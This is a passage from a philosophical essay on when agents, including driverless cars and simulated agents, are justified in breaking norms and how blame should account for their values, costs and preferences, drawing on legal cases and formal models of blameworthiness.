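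$$v(b) \succeq_P v(a)$$

An argument survives an attack if it appeals to a value that the audience ranks strictly higher than the attacking argument's value. An audience can accept a set of arguments together if none of them defeats another and the set can defeat any outside argument that defeats one of its members. Each audience has exactly one largest such set, unless some arguments that all appeal to the same value attack each other in a circle. Two agents can therefore agree on the facts, consider the same arguments and reason correctly, but still choose differently because they rank values differently.

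### Driving around an obstacle

Bench-Capon and Modgil apply the method to the British rule that drivers must keep to the left. They take the rule to serve two values, progress and safety. In their example, a driver finds a stationary obstacle in her lane while another vehicle approaches, and both drivers have room to stop. Each can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which makes 25 combinations of actions.

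A driver with an obstacle in her lane will hit it if she stays in that lane without stopping, even if she slows down. If she stops, she is safe but makes no progress. If she changes lane, she will collide head-on with the oncoming driver if he keeps going, but will only delay him if he stops. Mounting the pavement endangers an unknown number of pedestrians. A driver who ranks safety above progress will stop and wait. A reckless driver may change lane, relying on the oncoming driver to be less reckless than she is.

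If nothing is coming, she can change lane without endangering anyone. That is better than waiting behind the obstacle or using the pavement, so she can use the values to decide both whether to break the rule and how to break it. In this version, drivers who order the values differently would all do the same, because changing lane promotes progress without reducing safety.

Most people would probably say that a driver who passes a parked van on an empty road has broken no rule, because the rule has an exception for obstacles. In an earlier paper, *When and How to Violate Norms*, Bench-Capon and Modgil deliberately count any departure from the main rule as a violation, since no list of exceptions could be complete. This is convenient for designing software, but it blurs a difference in responsibility. If an exception applies, the driver has violated nothing and has nothing to answer for, but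 if she broke the rule for a good reason, others can still ask her what it was.

The example also leaves out how breaking rules affects trust. People step onto a crossing when the light is green for them because they trust drivers to stop. Frequent violations would weaken that trust, even if each were harmless. The method could include this by adding reliability to the list of values. A driver would then need a better reason to break the rule than saving a few seconds.

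### Which orderings are acceptable?

Bench-Capon and Modgil require that an ordering of values be acceptable before it can justify breaking a norm. Otherwise, a reckless driver could justify himself by saying that he cares more about progress than safety. They suggest several ways of judging whether an ordering is acceptable.

One criterion is that people may not rank their own lesser values above more important values of others, so a driver may not risk a stranger's life to arrive on time. Another is equality before the law, so if life matters most, it should not matter whose life is at stake. Bench-Capon and Modgil also want an agent's ordering of values to fit the priorities of the society it acts in. They propose to infer these priorities from court decisions, which often depend on a choice between values, and from stories people tell to teach morals. They don't recommend extracting the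 ordering statistically from large sets of past cases, because justified violations are exceptional, and a single court ruling can establish an exception that no statistical pattern would reveal.

These criteria can leave more than one acceptable ordering of values. In Aesop's fable, a grasshopper sings all summer while an ant stores food. Suppose the ant has promised to pay the grasshopper for her singing, but the harvest fails and there is only enough food for one of them. Bench-Capon and Modgil think the ant could justifiably keep its promise and starve, or break it and live. They quote Thomas Aquinas, who held that a person in urgent need may lawfully take another's property if there is no other remedy. But if the ant had plenty of food, no reasonable ordering would justify refusing to pay.

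Relying on a society's own priorities is risky. The courts of a slave society would rank an owner's property above a runaway's freedom, and Bench-Capon and Modgil note that Victorian England transported people for stealing food. Dignum also warns that what a society accepts isn't always morally acceptable. The first two criteria are more useful here because both rule out ranking an owner's property above another person's freedom. It therefore seems best to use courts and stories only to choose among value orderings that already treat people as equals.

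### A passenger who needs urgent care

Suppose a taxi passenger has a severe allergic reaction and is struggling to breathe. The hospital is five minutes away, and the nearest ambulance would take twenty minutes. The taxi comes to a red light, and a parked lorry hides part of the pedestrian crossing. One norm requires the driver to wait for the green light. Another requires people who carry passengers to get them to help quickly if their lives are in danger. The driver can't keep both norms, so she faces a *norm conflict*.

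| Option | Norms broken | Effect on the passenger | Effect on people at the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for green | Duty to get help quickly | Later treatment | No added risk |
| Stop, look, then edge across | Red light | Earlier treatment | Small risk |
| Drive through at speed | Red light and speed limit | Slightly earlier treatment | Serious risk |
| Pull over and call an ambulance | Duty to get help quickly | Much later treatment | No added risk |

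Whether the two norms conflict depends on the facts. If an ambulance were one minute away, the fourth option, calling an ambulance, would satisfy both norms.

The two values at stake are *care* for someone in danger and the *safety* of bystanders. If care ranks higher, the driver is justified in edging across. If she waits instead and the passenger dies, she is blameworthy, since she let the passenger's condition worsen for the sake of a less important value. If safety ranks higher, she is justified in waiting and blameworthy if she edges across. She is sanctionable for crossing under either ordering, even when she is not blameworthy.

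Both orderings of care and safety can be impartial. A person who ranks care above safety may do so whether she imagines herself in the taxi or on the crossing. A driver who valued her passenger's life above a pedestrian's because the passenger was paying her would be partial. Dignum's example of a driverless car leaves more room for partiality. In it, a car that prioritizes hedonism is more likely to protect its passenger, while one that prioritizes benevolence may protect pedestrians.

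The opposite verdicts arise partly because the method only ranks values and ignores how much is at stake. Suppose waiting adds 1 in 100 to the passenger's risk of dying, edging across has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone, and driving through at speed has a 1 in 50 chance. If every life counts equally, edging across is far better than waiting, and driving through at speed is worse than waiting. But if safety strictly outranks care, the driver must wait even at these odds. Ranking care strictly over safety gives no reason to edge across rather than speed, because both options promote care and demote safety. Bench-Capon and Modgil acknowledge that representing *degrees* of promotion needs further work, and they mention expected values as one way to handle uncertainty about what others will do.

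Reasonable people could still reach opposite verdicts after calculating the risks, but over a much narrower range of cases than under the strict rankings. Some people think it is worse to impose a risk on a bystander, who gains nothing from it, than to let an existing danger continue. They might want the passenger's risk to be many times greater than the bystander's before they would let the driver cross. The designers of a driverless taxi would face the same problem, but they would have to settle the trade-off before they knew who was in danger.

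### What to check before breaking a norm

The taxi driver has little time to compare orderings, and afterwards others will want to know whether her decision was sound. Singh and Singh (2023), in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, propose three checks for both purposes. They adapt them from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that anyone who addresses others in public makes several *validity claims*, each of which others can challenge. Singh and Singh apply these claims to conduct:

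- The *objective* claim concerns the facts. Is the passenger's life really in danger, and will crossing now save time?
- The *subjective* claim concerns the agent's beliefs and intentions. Does the driver believe that the passenger is in danger, and is that why she is crossing?
- The *practical* claim concerns whether the action is justified in its social context. Is the gain worth the risk to people behind the lorry?

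In principle, a violation must pass all three tests to be defensible. A driver who mistakes hiccups for choking may be sincere, but her objective claim fails. If her mistake was reasonable, she has an excuse rather than a justification. Singh and Singh also hold that an agent has a *duty* to break a norm only if it could foresee that compliance would lead fairly directly to harm, so a driver whose passenger merely looked tired would have no duty to cross.

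"Responsibility for Keeping and Breaking Norms" groups the reasons for a violation into five kinds: one's own interests, a client's interests, personal values, the public interest and protest against the norm itself. It then turns to court cases for evidence of how much weight each kind carries. In *Ploof v. Putnam*, a man caught in a storm tied his boat to a stranger's dock, and the owner's employee untied it. The boat was destroyed and the man's family were hurt. The Vermont Supreme Court held that necessity justified the trespass. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a patient told his psychiatrist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. Psychiatrists normally have to keep what patients tell them confidential, but California's Supreme Court allowed the woman's parents to sue because nobody had warned her or them.

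Singh and Singh prefer court cases to surveys because the disputes have real stakes and the parties contest them at length. But the cases don't always fit. Their examples for the public interest include a ban on smoking in aircraft, which is a norm and not a violation of one. They also use *Masterpiece Cakeshop*, in which a baker refused on religious grounds to provide a cake for a same-sex wedding, to show that personal values don't justify discrimination. But the US Supreme Court ruled for the baker, on the narrow ground that state officials had shown hostility to his religion, and left the general question open.

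They found no case of speeding to hospital in an emergency. They suggest that officials often overlook the offence if nobody was hurt, but that it would probably be unacceptable if it harmed someone. This is hard to reconcile with their view that the legitimacy of a decision should determine the sanction. Two taxi drivers could take the same small risk for the same good reason, and only one might hit a pedestrian. The accident may be evidence that the risk was larger than that driver thought, but it doesn't change her reasons for crossing.

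A person can be justified in breaking a norm and still owe compensation for the harm. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the ship damaged the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court found that the crew had acted prudently but still made the ship's owner pay for the damage. Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *Rules are Made to be Broken*, distinguish sanctions that compensate, like library fines, from sanctions that deter. They think an agent with good reason to break a norm may either accept the sanction as fair or expect others to waive it. Waiving makes more sense for sanctions that deter, since nobody wants to deter a driver from breaking a norm to save a life.

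The practical check requires the hardest moral judgement, and Singh and Singh give no general method for making it. Someone who ranks care above safety will think that the taxi driver passes, but someone with the opposite ranking may not. The checks still help show where people disagree. For example, they separate a dispute about whether the passenger was ill, which calls for medical evidence, from a dispute about how much risk to impose on pedestrians, which depends on values.

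### Giving reasons in a simulated pandemic

*Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) uses a computer simulation to study what happens when agents give reasons based on values. In its introductory example, Bella comes to the office without a mask. She knows the risk of infection is low, and masks aggravate her eczema. Since her colleague Alice cares about health, Bella mentions only the low risk and keeps her skin condition private.

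In the simulation, 200 agents moved between homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital and chose whether to wear a mask when they met someone. Half valued only freedom, which meant following their own preference about masks, and half valued only health. Expectations differed by place, so going without a mask lowered an agent's payoff at the hospital and raised it at a party. After acting, an agent gave a reason to an agent observing it. The observer updated its beliefs with any new facts in the reason, and accepted the reason if it would then have acted the same way itself.

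Tzeng and colleagues compared three societies. In the first, agents shared everything about their situation. In the second, they shared the decision rule they had used. In the third, called Exanna, they shared the rule but left out private facts unrelated to their own values or the observer's. Each society ran ten times for 30,000 steps, with these average results:

| Measure | Share everything | Share rules | Exanna |
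|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Social experience (−3 to 3) | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Private information kept back (0 to 1) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Departure from own goals (0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Social experience combines the payoff from an agent's own action with the feedback it receives from others. Tzeng and colleagues describe the improvement in accepted reasons as large, but it is only two percentage points. They also report the same effect sizes for accepted reasons as for social experience, which looks like a copying error. The gain in privacy follows largely from the design, since only Exanna agents could leave information out.

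The better social experience may result more from changes in behaviour than from persuasion. Freedom-loving agents in the Exanna society met more disapproval at first, and some then began to act against their own preferences. Their average payoff for their own actions was slightly lower than in the other societies (0.94 compared with 0.96), while the agents observing them did better. The pattern was similar when Tzeng and colleagues gave every agent a mixture of the two values, weighted 70 to 30. Observers accepted 63% of Exanna agents' reasons, compared with 61% and 60% in the other societies, though the difference from the society that shared everything was not statistically significant.

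The simulation provides some evidence that agents can explain themselves while revealing less private information and do at least as well. It provides little evidence about which violations are justified, because an observer accepts a reason whenever the observer would have acted the same way. It also doesn't test dishonesty. If an agent says there is no risk of infection, the observer believes it.

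### Can anyone cite a value afterwards?

If citing a value were enough to justify breaking a norm, people could justify almost any violation. A driver who ran a red light out of impatience could claim later that she was worried about her passenger. Bella's behaviour adds to this concern, since she picks the reason that will appeal to Alice. The formal method doesn't prevent this either, because whoever builds the model chooses which values each action is said to promote. Bench-Capon and Modgil illustrate this with the original fable, in which the ant refuses to feed the starving grasshopper. If the refusal promotes only the ant's pleasure, it is unacceptable, because the grasshopper's life matters more, but the same refusal becomes defensible if it promotes justice, because the grasshopper chose not to work and wants to live off those who did.

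The best reply is that a justification must consist of reasons that others can assess. They can check whether the passenger was ill, and whether the driver stopped to look before crossing and then went on to the hospital. They can ask whether she would accept the same reason from a driver who endangered her own child. Bench-Capon and Modgil's method also allows objections to the facts, to the predicted consequences and to the claim that an action promotes a value. If the ant appeals to justice, others can ask why the grasshopper deserves to die for singing all summer. With a driverless car, investigators could compare the explanation with an ordering of values that its designers had recorded before the journey.

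Sometimes a good reason exists but the agent didn't know about it. In the English case of *R v Dadson* (1850), a constable shot a man running away with stolen wood. The law allowed officers to shoot escaping felons, and the man was a felon because of earlier convictions, but the constable didn't know about them. The court upheld the constable's conviction. Singh and Singh's subjective check gives the same result, since a fact that played no part in his decision can't show that he decided well. Likewise, an impatient driver who didn't know her passenger was seriously ill may have done some good, but she deserves no credit for it.

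A reason can be open to assessment even if others disagree with it or don't hear it at the time. Singh and Singh cite the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who requires activists to explain publicly why they break the law. This requirement suits protests that aim to change the law, but the woman with a runaway in her barn could not explain herself without betraying him, and her neighbours would have rejected her reasons anyway. Her violation is justified because her reasons stand up to scrutiny by people who count the runaway as an equal.

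The reply is weaker against people who are honest about the facts and sincerely hold an ordering of values that others reject. If the ordering favors some people over others, as with a driver who thinks that strangers matter less than her passengers, others can object that it fails to treat people as equals. But if the taxi driver's ordering is impartial and she took only a small risk, people who would have waited may be unable to show that she was wrong. It would then be unfair to blame her for crossing, although she still owes an explanation to anyone she endangered. This doesn't settle what rule a city should adopt when its residents rank care and safety differently.

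## Do an agent's own preferences excuse it?

The taxi driver broke a norm for her passenger's sake. But agents often break norms simply because keeping them is what they least want to do. Dastani and Yazdanpanah describe a driverless car whose manufacturer guaranteed its passengers' safety by designing it to put them first. The car is about to hit Alice. It could spare her by running off the road or into a roadblock, but either might injure the passengers, so the car ranks both below hitting her. Does this ranking excuse the car if it hits her?

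"Responsibility for Keeping and Breaking Norms" doesn't settle whether the car's design excuses it, and says only that the design "may not be an ultimate reason" for letting the car off. A preference could excuse the car in two ways. It might mean that the car had no real alternative, or it might leave an alternative open but make it so burdensome that nobody could fairly insist on it.

### Unwilling or unable?

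Dastani and Yazdanpanah suggest the first possibility, that a decision the car ranks very low may not count as an alternative. As a general principle, this would excuse far too much. If lower-ranked options weren't alternatives, an agent that always does what it most prefers could never have done otherwise, so it would never be responsible for anything. A thief who prefers money to honesty, for example, would be excused for stealing.

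Watson (1982), in his edited anthology *Free Will*, imagines that he belongs to a nudist club and that the other members criticise him for staying dressed at dinner. He would rather keep his clothes on, but he is able to undress because he is awake, nobody is holding him and he knows how. If a phobia about exposing himself had kept him dressed, people would doubt that he was able to undress.

Watson finds in Roderick Chisholm's work the objection that being able to do something *if one chose to* is worth little to a person who cannot choose it. This seems to apply to the car, since its software determines what it prefers. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, uses a more mundane idea of control for machines, in which a system controls any action that results from its program running correctly. By that standard, a car with failed brakes doesn't control whether it hits Alice,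 but the car that puts its passengers first does. Beckers assumes this standard without arguing for it. Still, people who reject it because the car couldn't have had other preferences must explain why they blame humans, who didn't choose most of theirs either.

Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, notes that "he could not have done anything else" can have opposite effects. The words count in someone's favour if something stopped him from acting on his own view of the reasons. But when people say this of Martin Luther, they emphasise how fully the action was his own, because it reflected reasons he found compelling. The car resembles Luther in this respect. An alternative was available, and the car didn't take it because it compared the outcomes and acted on its ranking.

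### How cost reduces blame

The second possibility is that the alternative would have required too great a sacrifice. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) give a formula for this. In their motivating example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and did nothing. Whether Tom lived depended entirely on Bob, but people don't usually blame someone in Bob's position. Blameworthiness therefore comes in degrees, and depends on how far the agent could have lowered the chance of a bad outcome and how much the agent would have had to sacrifice to do so.

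Let $a$ be what the agent did, $a'$ something else it could have done and $\varphi$ the bad outcome. Then $\delta$ is how much likelier $\varphi$ was if the agent did $a$ than if it did $a'$, judged before it acted, or 0 if $a'$ was no better. The expected cost $c$ of an action includes effort, time, distress and danger. $N$ is a number greater than the cost of any option, and it sets how much cost matters. The degree of blameworthiness relative to $a'$ is

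$$\delta \times \frac{N-\max(c(a')-c(a),\,0)}{N}$$

If the alternative would have cost no more than what the agent did, the fraction is 1 and the agent's blameworthiness is not reduced. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value across all the alternatives.

Suppose the blue car has a clear view of Alice. If it turns right at once, it has a 0.9 chance of hitting her, and if it waits, a 0.1 chance, so $\delta$ is 0.8. With $N = 10$ and an extra cost of 2 for waiting, the blue car's blameworthiness is $0.8 \times 8/10 = 0.64$. A second car is in the same position, but its designers made it so averse to delay that the extra cost of waiting is 8. Its blameworthiness is $0.8 \times 2/10 = 0.16$.

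| Agent | δ | Extra cost of the alternative | Blame if N = 10 | Blame if N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient car | 0.8 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Impatient car | 0.8 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| Bob | 1.0 | 9.9 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

With a large $N$, the two cars are almost equally blameworthy, but Bob is highly blameworthy for not dying. A small $N$ excuses Bob but also greatly reduces the impatient car's blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect $N$ to vary with the situation, as does *Learning Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility and Blame* (2018), which adopts their definition. One could therefore use 10 for Bob and 100 for the cars. But anyone who chose those values would already have decided that Bob had a good reason for holding back and the impatient car did not, and $N$ would only record that decision.

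Taking the highest value across the alternatives matters for a car that puts its passengers first. Suppose blue could also have hit the roadblock, which would certainly have spared Alice ($\delta = 0.9$) but injured blue's passengers, at an extra cost of 9.5. Blue's blameworthiness relative to that option is less than 0.05, but its overall blameworthiness is still 0.64 because it could have waited. The passengers' injuries help to excuse the car only if no option with a lower cost would have protected Alice.

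These numbers don't measure whether the agent acted wrongly. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold that someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one is fully blameworthy for the one death, although most people think diverting it is reasonable. They admit that others might prefer the word "responsible" to "blameworthy" here.

### An agent that hates complying

The two cars did the same thing and put Alice in the same danger, but the impatient one receives a quarter of the blame. The same would apply to a human driver who hates waiting for pedestrians. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner derive costs from a utility function that represents the agent's own preferences, and they include emotional costs. If we accept those costs as given, the more an agent dislikes keeping a norm, the less blameworthy it is for breaking it.

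Another of their examples, which they use to analyse intention rather than blame, shows this. An agent can save both Tom and Jim, save only George, or do nothing. Saving Tom and Jim would ruin his new shoes. He gives each life saved a utility of 10, the ruin of his shoes −10.5 and the bother of a rescue −1. Saving George is therefore worth 9 to him and saving the other two 8.5, so he saves George. The burden on him of saving Tom and Jim would have been 10.5 greater than that of saving George, so with $N = 12$, his blameworthiness for Tom's death is $(12 - 10.5)/12$, or 0.125. If he had given the ruin of his shoes a utility of −0.5 and still left Tom to die, his blameworthiness would have been 0.96.

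Penalties proportional to blame would also be lowest for the agents that are hardest to deter. A car that strongly prefers not to wait needs a larger penalty to make it stop for Alice, but the formula assigns it less blame, so its penalty would be smaller.

The problem grows if agents consider their own future blame. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies agents that weigh rewards such as a shorter journey against the responsibility they would bear for a collision. It looks for Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies in which no agent would gain by changing only its own. If such an agent worked out its blame from the cost formula and its own preferences, its dislike of waiting would count twice, by making waiting less attractive and by lowering the penalty for not waiting. A manufacturer could reduce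 its cars' blame by making them more impatient.

Praise raises a similar difficulty. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that an agent deserves more praise for a good outcome if achieving it required a sacrifice, as when someone risks his life in a rescue. This implies that a driver who loathes pedestrians but grudgingly stops for one deserves more praise than a driver who stops gladly. In "Virtues and Vices" (1978), Philippa Foot distinguishes between sources of difficulty. Poverty makes it harder not to steal, and a poor person who doesn't steal deserves more credit. But being strongly tempted to steal is itself a sign of imperfect honesty. The same distinction seems right for blame. Danger and pain can make a norm harder to keep without reflecting badly on the agent, but contempt for the people the norm protects does reflect badly on the agent.

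### Whose costs should count?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner face a similar problem about beliefs. A driver who has had several beers may sincerely think he is unlikely to hit anyone. A lazy doctor who never read the warnings about a drug may sincerely think it is safe for a patient with a heart condition. If $\delta$ depended on what these two believed, both would be nearly blameless. But the formula accepts any set of probabilities, so one can use the beliefs the doctor would have had if he had read the warnings.

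Costs can be treated the same way. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) write in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* that the costs may be society's or a particular agent's. Their definition works with either, but whoever applies it has to state which. Halpern and his earlier co-author, however, expected people to be far from agreeing on what probabilities and utilities a "reasonable" person would have.

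Friedenberg and Halpern also give an example in which an option's availability doesn't depend on willingness. A hundred fishermen share a lake, and if ten or more overfish, all the fish will die. The fishermen could perhaps lobby politicians for a legal limit on catches. They might choose not to because lobbying is expensive, but they still could have done it. The relevant factors are the option's feasibility and its cost. A mere lack of enthusiasm therefore doesn't remove an option, but it can still count as a cost if emotional costs are included.

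The burden that an average person would bear is too crude a standard. Wearing a mask is harder on Bella than on her colleagues because it aggravates her eczema, so it would be unfair to judge her as though she had healthy skin. Someone with a severe fear of heights would find it much harder than most people to climb a ladder to rescue a child, and even people who don't share the fear can see that it is a burden.

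A better test is how heavy a burden complying would be for the agent, and how much that burden should weigh against the harm to others. We can't learn either from the agent's utilities. The man's −10.5 for his shoes shows only that he would rather let someone die than ruin them, not that he would suffer terribly without them. Losing a pair of shoes is a small setback, whatever he would sacrifice to avoid it. An impatient driver who waits for Alice loses a few seconds and feels some irritation. Waiting would be a serious burden if it gave him panic attacks, but not if he just strongly wanted to get home. This standard is close to Braham and van Hees's requirement that others could reasonably ask the agent to choose the alternative.

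Judging burdens in this way lets the evaluator's own values into the calculation, but the calculation already depended on value judgements. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave it partly to the modeller to decide which effects of an action count as costs, and they call the amount by which cost should reduce blame "somewhat subjective". A modeller who counts a driver's annoyance as a cost makes a moral judgement just as much as one who ignores it.

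In experiments by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues that the 2018 paper cites, ordinary people thought it more permissible to divert a trolley away from one person and towards another if the person on the main track was the agent's brother. The paper interprets this as people taking the agent's utility into account. But they may instead have thought that anyone is entitled to give a brother special weight. An experiment in which the agent saves something he loves for no good reason, such as his shoes, could help to separate these explanations. If people respond to utility alone, they should make the same allowance for him.

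### When indifference makes things worse

If we judge the impatient driver by reasonable costs, her impatience doesn't reduce her blame. Many people would blame her *more* because she cares so little about pedestrians. This follows from Strawson's view that resentment is a response to disregard. Philosophers use the term *quality of will* for the regard or disregard that an agent shows for others in acting.

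The cost formula has no term for how much the agent minds the bad outcome. Two drivers might each count waiting as a cost of 2, though one is horrified at the thought of hitting Alice and the other would drive on without much regret. The formula would give both 0.64. On the quality-of-will view, the second driver is worse, because she knew the risk to Alice and hardly cared about it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat intention as a component of moral responsibility separate from blameworthiness, but neither of their measures captures an agent's indifference to harm. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if he would have acted differently had his action not affected it. In one of their examples, Louis plants a bomb under a lunch table to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance. Sibella will be at the table too. Louis would have planted the bomb whether or not it affected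 her, so he doesn't intend her death. That seems a fair use of the word "intend", but his indifference to her death is what counts against him where she is concerned. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also leave open how blameworthiness and intention should combine.

On the quality-of-will view, a high cost of complying reduces blame when it reflects real hardship, but increases blame when it reflects how little weight the agent gave other people's safety. Bella shows no disregard for her colleagues by finding masks painful, and a frightened person who stays off the ladder may care deeply about the child. A single number for cost can't distinguish hardship from disregard, so one would at least need to record the hardship separately from how much the agent cared about the people at risk.

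This makes blame harder to assign, since other people can see what a driver did more easily than why she did it. Sometimes her conduct gives good evidence of her reasons. If she usually waits for pedestrians but drove on when her own child was ill, she probably cares about both. If she drives at people whenever she is a minute late, it is hard to believe she gives them much thought.

### Desires that a person rejects

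People sometimes act on desires they wish they didn't have. A driver may feel rage whenever a cyclist slows him down, hate himself for it and still drive too close. His rage may be weaker evidence of what he is like than it would be if he were proud of it.

Frankfurt tried to capture this difference in his 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", which Watson reprinted. People have first-order desires to do things, and they can also have *second-order volitions*, which means they want a particular desire to move them to act. Frankfurt imagines three drug addicts whose cravings are all irresistible. The first hates his addiction and struggles against it. He wants to act on his desire to refrain, and when he acts on the craving instead, he can truly say that a force other than his own will moved him. The second is a *wanton*, who acts on whichever desire is strongest and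 doesn't care which that is. The third is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore it if it faded.

The willing addict couldn't have refrained from taking the drug, but Frankfurt thinks he takes it freely and may be morally responsible for it, because he acts on a desire that he wants to act on. Under the cost formula, however, if he was certain to take the drug whatever he decided, $\delta$ is 0 and so is his blameworthiness. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a similar result for a voter who supports a candidate the army would certainly have installed anyway. Their measure concerns what the agent could have affected, whereas Frankfurt asks whether the action expressed what the agent wanted to be like.

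On Frankfurt's view, a preference does not excuse an agent who endorses it, so a driver who is proud of his rage cannot blame it for what he did. A driver who hates his rage has at most a partial excuse, unless he was as helpless as the unwilling addict. Most angry drivers are not that helpless and can slow down.

Watson doubts that second-order desires have the authority Frankfurt needs, because they are simply more desires, and a person could be as thoughtless about them as the wanton is about his cravings. The proud driver may never have asked himself whether it is sensible to want to be a man who frightens cyclists. Frankfurt allows that people can form second-order volitions capriciously. Watson thinks what matters is the person's judgement about what is worth doing.

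Scanlon also puts judgement at the centre, but he counts more as belonging to a person than Frankfurt does. On his account, desiring something usually means that some feature of it *seems* like a reason, even if the person judges on reflection that it isn't one. He thinks such attitudes ought to respond to the person's judgement, and that the person is answerable for them even when they don't. His example is a husband who sincerely believes that his wife's feelings matter but never thinks of them spontaneously, so he reminds himself to check how she would feel before he commits to any plan. She might be grateful for the effort, but could reasonably regret that he needs to make it.

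Scanlon thinks self-control matters more than spontaneous feeling between strangers, since nobody expects purity from everyone. This seems right for the driver who hates his rage. If he always gives cyclists enough room, he has broken no norm and they have little to complain about, though the rage is still a fault. If he drives at one of them, his remorse and past efforts make him less bad than the proud driver. But he can't disown the rage entirely, because at the time being held up seemed to him a reason to frighten someone.

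### Answering for tastes one did not choose

Someone might accept that a preference doesn't excuse an action but still object that having the preference was bad luck. The impatient driver didn't choose to find waiting unbearable, and perhaps it is unfair that the same norm is harder for him to keep than for a patient neighbour.

A similar complaint arises in political philosophers' debates over equality. Ronald Dworkin's "What Is Equality?" (1981) considers people with champagne tastes, who need more money than others to be equally satisfied with their lives. A fair society that aimed to make everybody equally satisfied would have to give them extra money, and people with modest tastes would pay for it. Dworkin thinks this is plainly unjust, particularly if someone cultivated the taste on purpose. He argues that people should have fair shares of resources and then take responsibility for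 what their tastes and ambitions cost.

G. A. Cohen, in "On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice" (1989), agrees about tastes that people deliberately cultivate but not about the rest. He compares Paul, who loves photography, with Fred, who loves fishing. Fishing is cheap where they live and photography is expensive, so Fred enjoys himself while Paul can't afford his hobby. Paul hates fishing and couldn't have helped hating it. Cohen thinks that an egalitarian should subsidise Paul's photography, since he is worse off through no fault of his own. For Cohen, the important distinction is between choice and bad luck, and a person's tastes can result from either.

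Dworkin answers that people don't normally regard what they care about as bad luck. Paul wouldn't take a pill to make him love fishing instead of photography. Dworkin makes an exception for cravings that a person wishes he didn't have, which he compares to handicaps. This resembles Frankfurt's distinction between the willing and the unwilling addict. Cohen later replied that Paul can be glad he loves photography and still think it bad luck that photography costs so much. This seems a good reply, since someone can love living by the sea and still be unlucky that houses there are expensive.

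The debate is about how to share money, so applying it to blame takes some care. Counting an agent's own costs in the blame formula resembles subsidising champagne tastes, since the driver who hates waiting is blamed less than his placid neighbour would be. Dworkin's position gives a simple reason to reject this. Cohen's doesn't support it either, even if the driver couldn't help his impatience. Everyone funds Paul's subsidy through taxes, whereas blaming the driver less for endangering Alice would leave her and other pedestrians with less protection from him than from his neighbour. If Cohen is right, the driver may at most have a claim on society for help, such as treatment or a job that allows him to avoid rush hour, but he has no claim to a weaker duty towards Alice.

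Cohen's view is more convincing when a norm protects something minor and burdens some people much more than others. If an office requires everyone to attend a noisy party, it is reasonable to make allowances for a colleague who finds parties miserable and can't help it, because her absence would slightly disappoint others rather than risk their lives.

### Installed preferences

Somebody deliberately gave the car its preference for its passengers, so the preference is not even bad luck in the ordinary sense. Watson makes a similar objection to Frankfurt. The citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* have been conditioned to want what their rulers find convenient, and they might also want to have those desires. They would then satisfy Frankfurt's conditions, though many people would hesitate to call them free. A manufacturer could likewise add a second-order preference, so that the car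 also preferred to have its preference for its passengers. It is hard to see how this would make the car more answerable for hitting Alice.

Scanlon holds that an attitude is a person's own because of its content and its settled place in their life, whatever its origin. He imagines a neuroscientist who stimulates a man's brain so that he briefly hates certain people and wants to harm them. Scanlon thinks this episode has no moral significance, because anyone would have reacted the same way and it reveals nothing about what the man is usually like. But if the neuroscientist changes the man permanently, so that he is angry whenever things go well for these people, Scanlon thinks he has become a worse person, just as if disappointment had embittered him naturally.

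This is convincing as a claim about what the man is now like. It is less clear whether it is fair to blame him for acting on the hatred, and Wallace's distinction between having a bad attitude and being a fair target of blame helps here. On the morning after the operation, the man has had no chance to notice the change, let alone resist it, and his victims might reasonably direct most of their anger at the neuroscientist. Ten years later, he has had plenty of chances to ask why he hates these people, so his excuse is weaker. If the operation also left him unable to see anything wrong with harming them, he is more like JoJo, the dictator's son, and the doubts about JoJo's responsibility apply to him too.

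Unlike this man, the car had no earlier character for the manufacturer to override. But it matters more whether the car can assess its ranking and change it for good reasons. If it can't, it can't be answerable for its preferences in Scanlon's sense. It is then like the small child whom people train instead of resenting, and it needs no excuse. If it can, its willingness to hit Alice to save its passengers from a few bruises is part of what it has to answer for. The preference doesn't excuse the car in either case, though it does give people a reason to question the manufacturer who chose it.

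## How do differences in preferences decide which norms bind?

The car ought to stop for Alice whatever it prefers, because her claim not to be run over doesn't depend on what any driver wants. Other norms depend much more on what people want. If enough passengers at a bus stop lost interest in queueing, the custom would disappear, and someone who walked straight onto the bus would break no norm. Whether the custom survives can depend on how preferences vary across all the passengers, though one passenger's preferences rarely matter.

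Saying that a norm "binds" people can mean that it is in force among them or that they ought to keep it. Differences in preferences affect both.

### Preferring to conform if others do

Cristina Bicchieri makes preferences part of the definition of a social norm in *The Rules We Live By* (2006). On her account, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people in it meet two conditions:

- they know that the rule exists and which situations it applies to;
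- they prefer to conform in those situations, provided they believe that enough others conform and that enough others expect them to.

Some people conform because they accept that others are entitled to expect it. Others conform only if they also think they might be punished or rewarded. Bicchieri calls everyone who meets the two conditions a *conditional follower*. The norm exists if there are enough conditional followers. People follow it if enough conditional followers also believe the others are doing their part.

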